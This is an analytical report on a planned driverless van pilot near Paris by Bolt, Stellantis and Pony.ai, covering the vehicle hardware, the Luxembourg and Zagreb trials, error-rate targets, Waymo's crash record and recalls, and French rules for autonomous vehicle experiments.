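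The computer contains four of Nvidia's Orin X chips, which together can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second. It has to process all the sensor readings inside the vehicle, because a mobile connection is too slow and unreliable for decisions about braking.

Pony.ai said the parts for its driving system cost 70% less than in the previous generation, and later announced a further 20% cut for 2026. Together, the two cuts would bring the parts to about a quarter of their earlier cost. These percentages exclude the vehicle and are based on production at Chinese volumes. A version for 33 European vans would cost more per vehicle, because Pony.ai and Stellantis would have to spread the engineering costs over so few vans.

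### What Nvidia would supply

Hyperion is a reference design in which Nvidia specifies a computer, a set of sensors and the basic software that connects them. A carmaker can build to that specification instead of starting from scratch. Hyperion 10, which Nvidia presented in October 2025, has two of the company's newer Thor chips, 14 cameras, nine radars, one lidar and 12 short-range ultrasonic sensors. A developer such as Pony.ai can run its own driving software on this equipment.

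Halos is a collection of safety measures. It includes chips that detect their own faults, tools for testing driving software in simulation, and a laboratory that inspects how partners' products work with Nvidia's. In a moving van, the useful parts would be those that detect a fault such as a computer memory error and start a switch to the backup. During development, engineers could use the simulation tools to repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times with small changes. Pony.ai would still have to provide evidence that its software will give way to a pedestrian on a particular street in north-west Paris, because Halos alone cannot provide it.

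In the October release on WebWire, the partners describe Pony.ai's technology as running on Hyperion. The cars in Luxembourg have older Nvidia chips and nine lidars, while Hyperion 10 has one lidar. The two are compatible because a developer can add sensors to a reference design, and Pony.ai may well have a newer system by 2028. The difference suggests that the Paris van would have a different computer from the cars Bolt is testing now, and perhaps a different arrangement of sensors. Pony.ai would then have to repeat part of its testing, even for software that had driven well in Luxembourg.

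### A trip from booking to a blocked street

A resident who wants to get home from a suburban station at eleven at night would enter her address in the Bolt app. Bolt would have to check that both ends of the trip are inside the area where the van can drive, and that the weather is suitable. If fog had closed the service, Bolt could offer her a car with a driver instead. Otherwise it would pick a van with enough charge and give her a meeting point, perhaps a short walk away if the van could not legally stop outside the station. Bolt would be responsible for setting the price, matching her with a van and handling any complaint about the wait.

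When a passenger gets in, the van has to check that the doors are shut and the seat belt is fastened. Stellantis would supply the sensors and locks for this, while Bolt would have to design the on-screen instructions. A VTC driver also helps with luggage or notices when a passenger feels ill. The partners have not explained how they would replace that help, which matters if they want to serve elderly people.

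Once the van moves off, the driving system, whose developer could be Pony.ai, takes over. The software first works out where the van is, typically by comparing the lidar's measurements with a detailed map, because satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres between tall buildings. It then uses the sensor readings to identify objects such as parked cars, cyclists and kerbs, a stage engineers call perception.

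The software next predicts how other vehicles will move. Kayser (2026), in *Bolt a Pony.ai testen aktuell zu Lëtzebuerg fënnef autonom Autoen*, gives roundabouts as one of the difficulties for robotaxis in Europe. Prediction is hard there because a car already on the roundabout might leave before it reaches the van or continue across the van's path. The software estimates how likely each possibility is and revises the estimate as the car slows down or signals.

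During planning, the software compares possible paths and speeds for the van. It has to reject those that come too close to another road user, but it can't be too cautious. A van that entered roundabouts only when they were empty could wait through the whole rush hour. At 30 km/h the van travels just over eight metres a second, so the software has to repeat the process many times each second. It sends the chosen steering and braking requests through the interface, and Stellantis's controllers carry them out. Developers increasingly train one neural network to do several of these jobs together, so the stages can be less distinct in the software than in this description.

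Near the passenger's home, a removal lorry fills a narrow one-way street, and the van stops behind it. The software has to detect that this is not an ordinary queue and that waiting, as the van would at a red light, will not help. It requests remote assistance and sends live pictures. An assistant sees two people carrying a wardrobe and proposes that the van turn in a nearby car park entrance and take another route. The driving system checks that the manoeuvre is safe and carries it out. The assistant does not steer, because a delay on the mobile network could be dangerous. If the connection fails, the van stays where it is with its hazard lights on.

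Bolt would tell the passenger about the delay and, if the van could not get out, send another car. Someone would also have to fetch the van, and it is unclear who would employ that person or the assistant. Pony.ai knows best what its software can do in an unusual situation, while Bolt is learning to run fleets and will already be in contact with the passenger. It would be sensible for Pony.ai to make the technical decisions and for Bolt to deal with the passenger and recover the van, but the partners would need to agree on who does what before the first trip. Legal liability for a crash could be divided differently.

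### The agreements of 2025

The Paris plan grew out of several agreements between pairs of companies. Pony.ai opened a base in Luxembourg in 2024. In April 2025 the country's mobility ministry gave it a permit to test Level 4 vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai granted Level 4 autonomous driving test permit in Luxembourg*. That October, Stellantis and Pony.ai signed a non-binding agreement to develop and test robotaxis in Europe. They planned to fit Pony.ai's software to an electric medium-size van, start by testing a Peugeot e-Traveller in Luxembourg, and expand gradually to other European cities from 2026.

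Bolt made its own arrangement with Pony.ai. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight, the two companies would start with safety tests and first deployments in 2026, and Bolt hoped to offer fully driverless cars in the EU about a year later. Bolt and Stellantis then agreed in a December 2025 memorandum to "jointly explore" driverless vehicles for commercial use. They planned to begin trials in European countries in 2026, move on to prototypes and pilot fleets, and gradually increase to industrial scale. Their initial target for production was 2029.

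The memorandum is non-binding. The commercial terms, and even the companies' roles and responsibilities, depend on later contracts, approvals and technical conditions. Bolt has not committed to buying a set number of vans, and Stellantis has not promised a price. A carmaker would normally want a firm order before paying for a production line, and an operator would want to see the vehicle working before ordering it. The Luxembourg trial could help both companies, though it has not used the van so far.

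#### Starting in Paris before production

If Stellantis keeps to its 2029 date, any vans carrying passengers near Paris in 2028 will be prototypes or part of a pilot fleet. Stellantis could take ordinary electric vans from an existing factory and have a specialist workshop fit the extra brakes, wiring and sensors, which is quite feasible for 33 vehicles but would be slow and expensive for thousands.

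The vans might also differ slightly from one another, as engineers improve the design between the first and the last. This complicates the safety evidence, because a fault in one version of the wiring may not exist in another. If Stellantis changes the brakes or moves the sensors for production, the developer will have to repeat some tests before using the Paris results as evidence that the production van is safe.

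The early vans would also be a poor guide to cost. The Métropole wants to know the economic conditions for a wider service, but vans built in a workshop, with few spare parts and with engineers on hand for repairs, will cost far more to buy and maintain than production ones. The evaluators could measure how many trips each van makes, how far it drives empty and how often it needs help, but they would have to rely on Stellantis for the vehicle's future price.

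In October 2025 Stellantis said it aimed to start production in 2028 under a separate programme with Nvidia and Uber. If it does, Paris might receive some early production vans in time for the planned start, although Uber would presumably have first claim on them. The partners could also begin with the Chinese cars from the Luxembourg trial, but Stellantis would then lose its main role in the project.

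#### The goal of 100,000 vehicles

Browning (2026) reports in *Bolt starts self-driving operations in Luxembourg* that Bolt's target of 100,000 driverless vehicles by 2035 covers Europe and the wider region of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which extends beyond the EU into Central Asia.

To get from five cars in November 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2035, Bolt would have to double its fleet about every seven and a half months for nine years. Growth from such a small start always looks fast, so annual production may be a better measure. If most of the vehicles arrive between 2029 and 2035, Bolt will need more than 14,000 a year. A large carmaker could build that many vans, and Stellantis would not have to supply them all, since Bolt also plans to work with other manufacturers. It would be harder to get the driving system approved in dozens of countries and to keep the vehicles busy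 enough to pay for themselves.

### The Luxembourg trial

The three companies announced the trial on 8 June 2026 at a campus for mobility companies in Bissen, north of Luxembourg City. In Stellantis's release, they said they would test safety, performance, regulatory readiness and daily fleet operations, and aim for "driverless readiness" by the end of the trial. This means they hope to show that the car could manage without a safety operator, though they would still need permission to remove the operator.

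Bolt chose Luxembourg largely for its rules. In Luxembourg Trade & Invest's *Bolt, Pony.ai and Stellantis test self-driving in Luxembourg*, Marc Naether, who handles Bolt's public policy in the Benelux countries, explains that companies can test automated vehicles on public roads there for research, even though the country has no law on commercial services yet. He also liked the mix of urban and rural roads, the hills and the mild climate. Luxembourg Trade & Invest promotes the country to foreign companies, so some praise is to be expected. But Bolt did get a permit, and the government hopes to have automated driving nationwide by 2028.

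The companies have started more slowly and with less than they described in June. The table compares their plans with the situation in early December.

| | Plans in June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | First cars on the road before the summer | Launch announced on 26 November |
| Vehicles | Pony.ai's seventh-generation cars and a Stellantis midsize van | Five Arcfox Alpha T5 SUVs |
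| Fleet | Up to 30 | Five |
| Area | Bissen, then the airport and Luxembourg City | Bissen and Niederanven |
| Person aboard | Driverless readiness by the end of the trial | A safety operator in every car |

The permit explains at least part of the delay. Naether was still waiting for it when he described the project, and it took effect only on 1 November, according to Tageblatt's *Fahrerlose Autos in Niederanven und Bissen* (2026). The start therefore slipped by about five months, even though Bolt had picked Luxembourg for its favourable rules and the developer had held its own test permit there since 2025. The Paris partners would be wise to allow more time than that, since they need approval for a less familiar vehicle on denser streets.

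The companies showed one Stellantis van alongside three Arcfox cars at the launch, according to Paperjam's *Bolt is taking on Uber in Luxembourg*, but they do not appear to have said when the van will begin driving in Luxembourg. The Arcfox is a reasonable choice for a first test, because Pony.ai has already fitted its system to that model and Bolt can start learning without waiting for Stellantis. But the van is longer and taller, with different blind spots and brakes, and Pony.ai will need time to adapt the software to it. If the van joins the year-long trial only towards the end, the companies will have little European experience with it before 2028.

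#### What the cars are doing now

The five cars drive themselves in normal traffic. Kayser writes that the safety operator should in principle only watch the car and touch nothing. A careful operator will often brake before finding out whether the software would have done so, so an intervention does not necessarily mean that the car was about to crash. Engineers can later replay the sensor recordings to work out what the car would have done. The reasons for each intervention would be more useful to the Paris partners than the total number, because a hundred needless interventions may matter less than one where the software failed to detect a cyclist.

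Nobody outside the companies can book a ride. Before carrying passengers, Bolt would have to agree a later phase with the Luxembourg authorities, and it has given no date for that phase, according to Browning. Charlotte Eisner of Bolt had earlier expected driverless operation in 2027, subject to approval. The government also expects to adopt a law on commercial services in 2027. Any delay to the law would delay paid rides, even if the cars were ready.

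The trial should last a year and gradually extend to Luxembourg City. Bissen and Niederanven have some of the narrow roads and roundabouts that the vans would encounter near Paris, but much less traffic. The later months in Luxembourg City will be more informative for the Paris plan, especially about how the software handles buses, cyclists and badly parked vehicles. Tageblatt reports that Bolt will expand the fleet and the area if the test goes well. With a late November start, the trial would end only weeks before 2028, so the partners would have to choose routes and prepare vans for Paris while the most relevant results were still coming in.

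Eisner called 30 cars "the magic number" for testing the service in Luxembourg, because Bolt has to learn how to maintain, charge and position the vehicles as well as drive them. This may explain why she offered up to 33 for Paris. A technician can deal with the problems of five cars as they come up, but with 30 Bolt will find out whether cars queue for the same charger, how many are out of service on a normal day and how many staff it needs at night. The Paris fleet would cover five municipalities, so it might need more than one depot to keep its vans from spending a good part of the day driving empty to and from their base.

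Uber will also gain from Pony.ai's experience in Luxembourg through its partnership there with the transport company Emile Weber, which uses the same system. The two competing platforms could therefore offer much the same driving, and would have to compete on price, waiting times and the app. Pony.ai benefits because it collects experience from both fleets. Bolt, however, has a reason to consider other suppliers, and the June release mentions "various technology partners" for its later projects.

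Before the Paris launch, Bolt and Pony.ai plan to deploy vehicles in Málaga, in southern Spain, with the first due in early 2027, according to AtmoGreen Studio. Eisner told Browning's publication, Zag Daily, that Bolt could move faster in some markets than in Luxembourg. By 2028, Bolt may have experience from several cities, but it will also have to divide engineers and money among several small fleets.

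### The Zagreb service

Pony.ai's system already carries paying passengers in Zagreb, Croatia. Verne, a company linked to the Croatian electric carmaker Rimac, opened the service in April 2026 with ten Arcfox Alpha T5 cars running Pony.ai's seventh-generation system, the same car and system that Bolt is now testing. At launch, Verne kept a trained operator in each car.

In 2024 Verne presented its own two-seat electric car without a steering wheel or pedals, and planned to use a driving system from Mobileye, an Israeli company. It instead launched its service with a Chinese car that already had a working Chinese system. Bolt and Stellantis have made a similar choice in Luxembourg. Stellantis would find it easier than Verne to put its own vehicle on the road, because it would be adapting a van it already builds, but Verne's experience shows how tempting it is to keep using a car that already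 works.

Verne's service in Zagreb can help the Paris partners learn things they cannot yet learn from the Luxembourg trial, for example how long people will wait for a ride and whether they come back after trying one out of curiosity. Verne launched with ten cars, too few to reveal much about city traffic. The launch fleet also could not show that a robotaxi is cheaper to run than a taxi, because Verne had to pay for both the driving system and the person sitting in the car.

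## The safety target and the record of driverless fleets

Stellantis's safety target for its driverless vehicles is an error rate of 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. No fleet has driven long enough to show that it meets such a rate. The best evidence on how driverless cars behave in traffic comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same American cities. Pony.ai, the only developer the partners have named for Paris, has published much less evidence.

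### What an error rate of 10⁻⁸ means

According to Kapela, Anne-Laure Vincke, who is responsible for innovation at Stellantis, told the October conference that the company must reach 10⁻⁸ "en termes de taux d'erreur" (in terms of error rate). She said this would guarantee not the slightest incident in 100 million hours, and called it a precondition for deployment.

Stellantis can reasonably aim for a rate of 10⁻⁸ events per hour, but it can't guarantee that no event will occur. At that rate, a fleet would have one event per 100 million hours on average. Because events do not arrive at regular intervals, the chance of having none in that time is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so a fleet that met the target exactly would more likely than not have at least one. For a 95% chance of having none, the rate would have to be about 20 times lower.

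The number matches a limit in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard sorts hazards into four levels, from A to D, according to how badly someone could get hurt, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could cope with it. Level D is the strictest and usually covers steering and brakes. At that level, random hardware failures that could cause the hazard should occur less often than 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Vincke described her figure as a matter of "sécurité de fonctionnement", which is close to the French engineering term for dependability. She was probably referring to the vehicle base, which Stellantis supplies, rather than every mistake a van could make in traffic.

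Random hardware failures include cracked solder joints and worn-out electric motors. Engineers can estimate how often such parts fail by testing thousands of them under heat and vibration, and by studying repair records from ordinary cars. They can then calculate how much a backup helps. If each of two brake units fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, provided the failures are independent. That condition is difficult to meet, because water in a shared connector could disable both units at once.

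A van can make a driving mistake without any part failing. The cameras and the computer may work perfectly while the software mistakes a police officer's raised hand for a pedestrian's wave. Every van with the same software would probably make the same mistake in the same situation, and a second computer running the same program would repeat it. The error rate also depends on how often the vans meet an officer directing traffic, so the same system can have a low rate in a quiet town and a high one next to a football stadium. Stellantis could therefore reach 10⁻⁸ for the brakes and steering and still supply a van that drives badly. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind but does not set a universal numerical limit.

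### How long a road test would take

A fleet would have to drive about 300 million hours without a single event to show, with 95% confidence and without relying on calculations about parts, that the rate was 10⁻⁸ per hour or lower. If the true rate were exactly 10⁻⁸ per hour, the chance of seeing no event in T hours would be e^(−T/100,000,000), which falls to 5% at about 300 million hours.

If the 33 vehicles that Bolt has mentioned ran day and night, they would log about 289,000 hours a year and need roughly 1,040 years to reach the required total, assuming no events. A single event would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours, or 1,640 years. The vans would take longer in practice because they also have to charge and wait for passengers, and any substantial software update would, strictly speaking, restart the count. Even the 100,000 vehicles that Bolt wants by 2035 would need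 about four months of continuous driving without an event.

Vincke's figure is 16 to 27 times lower than the death rate per hour of driving in mainland France. About 3,200 people die each year on the roads there, and vehicles cover roughly 600 billion kilometres, which gives 5.3 deaths per billion kilometres. At an assumed average speed of 30 km/h, which suits a van in a dense suburb, the rate is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one death in a little over six million hours. At 50 km/h it would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. The gap is much larger if "incident" includes minor damage such as a scraped bumper.

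### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash data and updates them regularly. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) with no human driver, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they had:

- 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone
- 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle
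- 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death

Waymo's cars had roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. About three crashes caused serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected. Waymo counts a crash in this second category only once it has the police report, so the three could still rise a little.

The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. There were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected (15 instead of 404), and 93% fewer with pedestrians (seven instead of 93). Rear-end crashes were reduced by only 48%, and they now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, but a car that always obeys the speed limit and brakes early may well surprise the driver behind it. The Paris partners should consider this risk when they carry eight people in a van.

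#### The comparison method

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that US law requires it to send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. They include every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment, whoever caused it. The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and traffic counts in the same counties. They cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them for a useful comparison.

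Waymo then raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because a dense city centre has more crashes per mile than a quiet residential area.

Both corrections change the human rate considerably, but without the first one, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The airbag figures have no such correction and also show an 82% reduction.

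At an average speed of 30 km/h, Waymo's entire driverless record comes to about 14.5 million hours, less than a twentieth of the hours needed to test Vincke's target. The table gives the main results in the same unit. The rates are approximate, and the French figure is for deaths, while the others are for vehicles in crashes.

| Event | Average hours between events at 30 km/h | Multiple of the 10⁻⁸ rate |
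|---|---|---|
| Stellantis target | 100 million | 1 |
| Road death, French average | 6.3 million | 16 |
| Serious injury or death, Waymo | 5 million | 20 |
| Serious injury or death, human drivers in Waymo's cities | 250,000 | 400 |
| Any injury, Waymo | 80,000 | 1,250 |
| Any injury, human drivers in Waymo's cities | 14,000 | 7,000 |

If "not the slightest incident" covered every injury crash, Waymo would miss the target by a factor of more than a thousand, despite being much safer than the drivers around it. Even a perfect system would miss the target, because other drivers would still hit the van. This is another reason to read the target as a limit on dangerous hardware failures.

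### Criticisms of the figures

The most obvious worry is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, therefore did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

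The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. The IIHS rate of 4.06 covers all crashes that police would normally hear about, yet Waymo's corrected human rate for injury crashes alone is almost as high, at 3.77. The two analyses also differ for San Francisco, the densest of the cities, where Waymo calculates 90% fewer injury crashes and the IIHS found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Part of the difference arises because the IIHS counted minor collisions, which probably fell less than serious ones. Waymo's weighting by district may explain some of the rest. In Austin, the IIHS found 4% more crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

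Across all the cities, however, the IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. A reduction of about four-fifths is therefore fairly well supported for these cities.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a different objection. He told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the software and vehicles keep changing, so miles from several years ago may be a poor guide to today's cars. Waymo replies that researchers routinely group versions of a safety technology together, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. About four-fifths of the distance came after the period that the IIHS studied, which supports the second point. But a faulty update could cause trouble for several weeks without noticeably changing an average over 271 million miles.

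The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure its cars' effect on roads as they are. It has better evidence on old cars. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average vehicle and 90% fewer than recent models. There is no comparable study of professional drivers, because American ride-hailing companies do not publish the necessary data. That comparison would matter most for Bolt, because its vans would partly replace sober professional drivers.

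Some of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably helps the injury figures slightly, but the airbags in a Waymo car deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set them off fell by 95%. Reimer also points out, fairly, that staff help the cars remotely, so the record reflects both the cars and the people who support them. The Paris partners therefore could not expect similar results from the driving software alone.

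Waymo accepts that it cannot yet draw conclusions about deaths. At the average French rate, 437 million kilometres of human driving would result in about 2.3 deaths, so a fleet could record none by chance. In a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests the software could save lives, but Waymo chose the crashes and ran the simulation.

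### The freeway suspension and recalls of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating cars without a human driver on the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of its cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. Another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets, although it kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

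Waymo had already stopped them once in 2026, after similar incidents in May, and began bringing them back in late July with corrections. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, made after cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Despite the corrections, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

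Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. An American recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which a company can often correct with a software update. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no final correction for that defect and is keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerns people who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. Waymo finished updating the software for this defect on 6 November, as reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

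NHTSA is also investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to prevent this, but most of the violations came after the update. Federal investigators are separately examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

These events are consistent with the crash figures, since the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries and the comparison excludes freeways. But they show that a fleet with a low crash rate can still drive dangerously, because driving through a closed lane harms nobody until there is a worker in it. Regulators in California could act on the behaviour without waiting for someone to get hurt because they knew about individual incidents. The Paris partners have not promised to disclose such incidents.

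The repeated failures also suggest that driving mistakes are hard to correct. Closed lanes differ in their cones, signs and barriers, so an update that handles earlier closures may fail on a new one. Waymo has more driverless experience on American roads than any other company and still needed several attempts. The Paris partners could avoid fast roads, but they could hardly avoid roadworks or police officers, especially if they want to serve major events.

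### Pony.ai's record

Pony.ai's fleet grew from about 1,700 vehicles earlier in 2026 (Katanich, *Robotaxis are coming to Europe*) to 2,768 by 30 September. The company was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony.ai, 2026). Its service area in Guangzhou, in southern China, exceeds 1,000 square kilometres, making it larger than the whole Métropole du Grand Paris. All three of its seventh-generation models, including the Arcfox that Bolt is testing in Luxembourg, now carry paying passengers in China with nobody at the wheel.

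It is harder to establish how far Pony.ai's cars have driven without a human driver. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's Global Autonomous Driving Mileage Tops 100 Million Kilometers* (2026) reports that the company passed 100 million kilometres in August. That total combines testing and operation, and may include the driverless lorries that Pony.ai also develops. During tests, a safety operator may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused. The total is therefore not comparable with Waymo's 437 million kilometres, all of which its cars drove without a human driver.

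Pony.ai does not appear to publish its driverless mileage and crash count together, so outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate. Such gaps are common in the industry. The IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies in its American data did not disclose their mileage.

Few incidents are known, but without systematic reporting the low number is weak evidence of safety. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car without a driver hit a central divider and a road sign in Fremont, California. Nobody was hurt, but the state suspended the company's driverless permit, and Pony.ai recalled three cars to correct the software. In the autumn of 2026 a passenger's hand got caught in one of its cars in Shenzhen. The police ruled this an accident, not a traffic collision, while Pony.ai blamed the passenger, who had minor injuries, according to Gasgoo's *Hand Caught in Autonomous Vehicle?*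 (2026). Such an event would not appear in crash statistics, but the Paris partners should take it seriously because they want to carry elderly people in vans with no driver to watch the doors.

The price of insurance is the best indirect evidence. Pony.ai says that insuring one of its seventh-generation cars in China now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. The fall is encouraging because insurers see the claims and lose money if they underestimate them. But the premium also depends on repair costs, the size of the contract and what the policy covers, and there is no driver to compensate. The lower premium therefore doesn't show that the cars have 60% fewer crashes.

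#### What Zagreb adds

The service in Zagreb is closer to what the partners plan for Paris. By the end of October its cars had driven more than 200,000 kilometres and made several thousand passenger trips. In September, Pony.ai began carrying invited passengers there with nobody at the wheel, which it describes as a European first. Bolt has not reached this stage in Luxembourg.

The distance is still far too short to establish a crash rate. At the human rate that Waymo uses for American cities, an average driver would have about 0.5 injury crashes in 200,000 kilometres, and would more likely than not have none. Safety operators also sat in the cars for at least the first five months. Pony.ai can use Zagreb to show that its system copes with European signs, trams and junctions, but it cannot yet show that the system is safer than a human driver.

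### Applying these results to the Paris suburbs

Waymo's percentage reductions would not apply directly to Paris, even if Waymo ran the service there. Its rate of injury crashes is fairly similar in every city, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles. The rate for human drivers varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, which largely explains why the reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. France has about a third fewer road deaths per kilometre than the United States. If its rate of injury crashes in dense suburbs is also lower, the same driving system would achieve a smaller percentage reduction there.

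North-west Paris also has narrower streets than Phoenix, more roundabouts, and unmarked junctions where drivers must give way to the right. Motorcyclists ride between lanes of traffic, as they legally do in California, where Waymo's cars have driven more than half their miles. Across all five areas in Waymo's record, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes with motorcycles than human drivers. The record includes almost no driving in snow, but snow is less of a problem in Paris than heavy rain on a winter evening. Quartz (2026) notes analysts' objection that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The Paris vans would probably do the same, so the objection matters less for a trial in five municipalities than for a service across the region.

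It is much less reasonable to apply Waymo's results to Pony.ai, because the companies use different sensors, maps, software and training data, and each decides for itself when a system is ready to drive alone. Waymo has shown that a driverless fleet can be much safer than human drivers in a large city, but not that every Level 4 system will be. Pony.ai's experience in the crowded streets of Guangzhou and Shenzhen may be a better guide to Paris than Waymo's, but only if the company shares the details.

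The partners would also need evidence about the system in a Stellantis van, much of it from simulation, test tracks and supervised driving before the launch. French authorities will want a safety file for the system and its routes anyway. The partners could ask Pony.ai for its driverless kilometres and a record of every injury crash and serious software error in China and Zagreb. If the company wants to keep this information confidential, an outside expert could check it. Bolt is well placed to insist on this while it can still choose between suppliers.

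### What 33 vehicles could measure

A small pilot could not establish how often the vans injure people. If each of the 33 vehicles made 20 trips a day and drove seven kilometres per trip, including the empty drive to the passenger, the fleet would cover about 1.7 million kilometres a year. French police record just over 50,000 injury crashes a year, or about one for every 12 million kilometres driven. Since most crashes involve two vehicles, the average vehicle is in one about every six million kilometres. At that rate, the pilot fleet would have an injury crash every three or four years.

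At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers in American cities, the same fleet would have about four injury crashes a year. That rate is much higher mainly because it covers only city streets and includes very minor injuries and an allowance for unreported crashes. An evaluator could make the vans look excellent or mediocre by choosing one rate over the other. The partners should agree on a definition and calculate a local rate for human drivers before the first van carries a passenger.

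More frequent events would give useful answers much sooner. If safety operators intervened once every 5,000 kilometres, the evaluators would have almost 340 interventions a year, enough to know the rate to within about 11%. They could also tell whether an update had helped, since a fall from 84 interventions in one quarter to 42 in the next would be very unlikely to happen by chance. They would have to review the recordings, though, because interventions might also fall if the operators became more relaxed. Once the operators had left, the evaluators could use requests for remote assistance in a similar way.

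Stoppages are easier to interpret. If a van got stuck once in every 500 trips, the evaluators would have about 480 cases a year. For each, they could record how long the van blocked the road, whether it held up a bus or an ambulance, and whether someone had to fetch it. A mayor would probably hear about stoppages before any other problem.

Near misses come closest to measuring danger. Researchers often measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, and treat a gap of a second or so as a near miss. The vans' sensors can record these gaps, but cameras at a few junctions would be better because they would also capture ordinary cars. Within months, the evaluators could compare the vans with human drivers at the same crossing and time of day. Nobody knows exactly how many near misses correspond to one injury, so the comparison would give an early warning but not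 a casualty rate.

The partners would do better to stage rare situations than to wait for them to occur. Waymo's recalls provide a list, including a lane closed with only a few cones and an officer who disappears behind a lorry halfway through a signal. A test team could try dozens of versions on a closed track in a week and repeat them after every software update.

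## What the law requires before passengers can ride

French law gives the partners two ways to put driverless vans on public roads. For the 2028 trial, they would almost certainly ask the transport minister to authorise an experiment, which could be ready that year, though probably with a safety operator in each van. A regular service in 2030 would come under permanent rules that require independent assessors to examine the vans, the control centre and the streets where the vans will run. The Métropole has no general power to open a paid transport service, and a car without a driver does not fit the legal definition of a VTC (private-hire car).

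### Authorisation for an experiment

Under the French government's *Ordonnance n° 2016-1057* (2016), the transport minister authorises each experiment after consulting the interior minister and, where relevant, the bodies that manage the roads, control traffic and organise local transport. Île-de-France Mobilités could therefore be consulted on the Paris trial without being a partner. Companies and public bodies have run about 200 experiments in eight years, more than half of them in public transport, according to Kapela.

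The partners' phrase "by experimentation" suggests they plan to use this procedure. It also suits their vehicle, because it allows prototypes that do not yet have full European approval, and Stellantis does not expect to start production for Bolt until 2029.

Université Gustave Eiffel's *Dossier de demande d'autorisation d'expérimenter un véhicule autonome* (2021) is a model application for permission to test an autonomous vehicle. It has separate parts on the vehicle, the experiment, the route and the security of the computer systems, plus a list of every road the vehicle will use. According to the legal publisher WebLex, the applicant must also analyse cybersecurity risks and explain how it will reduce them during the trial.

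The organiser must also write an annual report. According to WebLex, it covers energy use, effects on transport services and any situation that proved critical in practice, with the weather, road and traffic conditions at the time. These requirements are more specific than the safety heading in the partners' evaluation plan. The partners could answer some of the doubts about their "aggregated" data by publishing this report.

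Parliament amended the ordinance in 2019 to allow experiments with nobody at the wheel, but only if a driver supervises the vehicle from outside and is ready to take control at any moment. Ordinary remote assistance, which doesn't include steering, would probably not meet that condition. If the partners had to employ one outside driver per van, they would save nothing by removing the safety operator.

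Anne-Marie Idrac, the government's high representative for automated mobility, recommended changing these rules in a report on national strategy, the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Mobilités routières automatisées et connectées* (2025). She found that the experimental framework, in force since 2018, no longer met applicants' needs. The state designed it for prototypes, but companies now want to test complete services. Her non-binding proposals include allowing more remote intervention. Without such a change, the simplest way to carry passengers in 2028 would be to keep a safety operator aboard.

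### The permanent regime

The government created the permanent regime with an ordinance in April 2021 and a decree that June. It added orders on assessors and remote staff in August 2022, and a decree extending the regime to goods in 2024. In April 2025 Idrac reported that no project had yet moved from experiments to a service under these rules.

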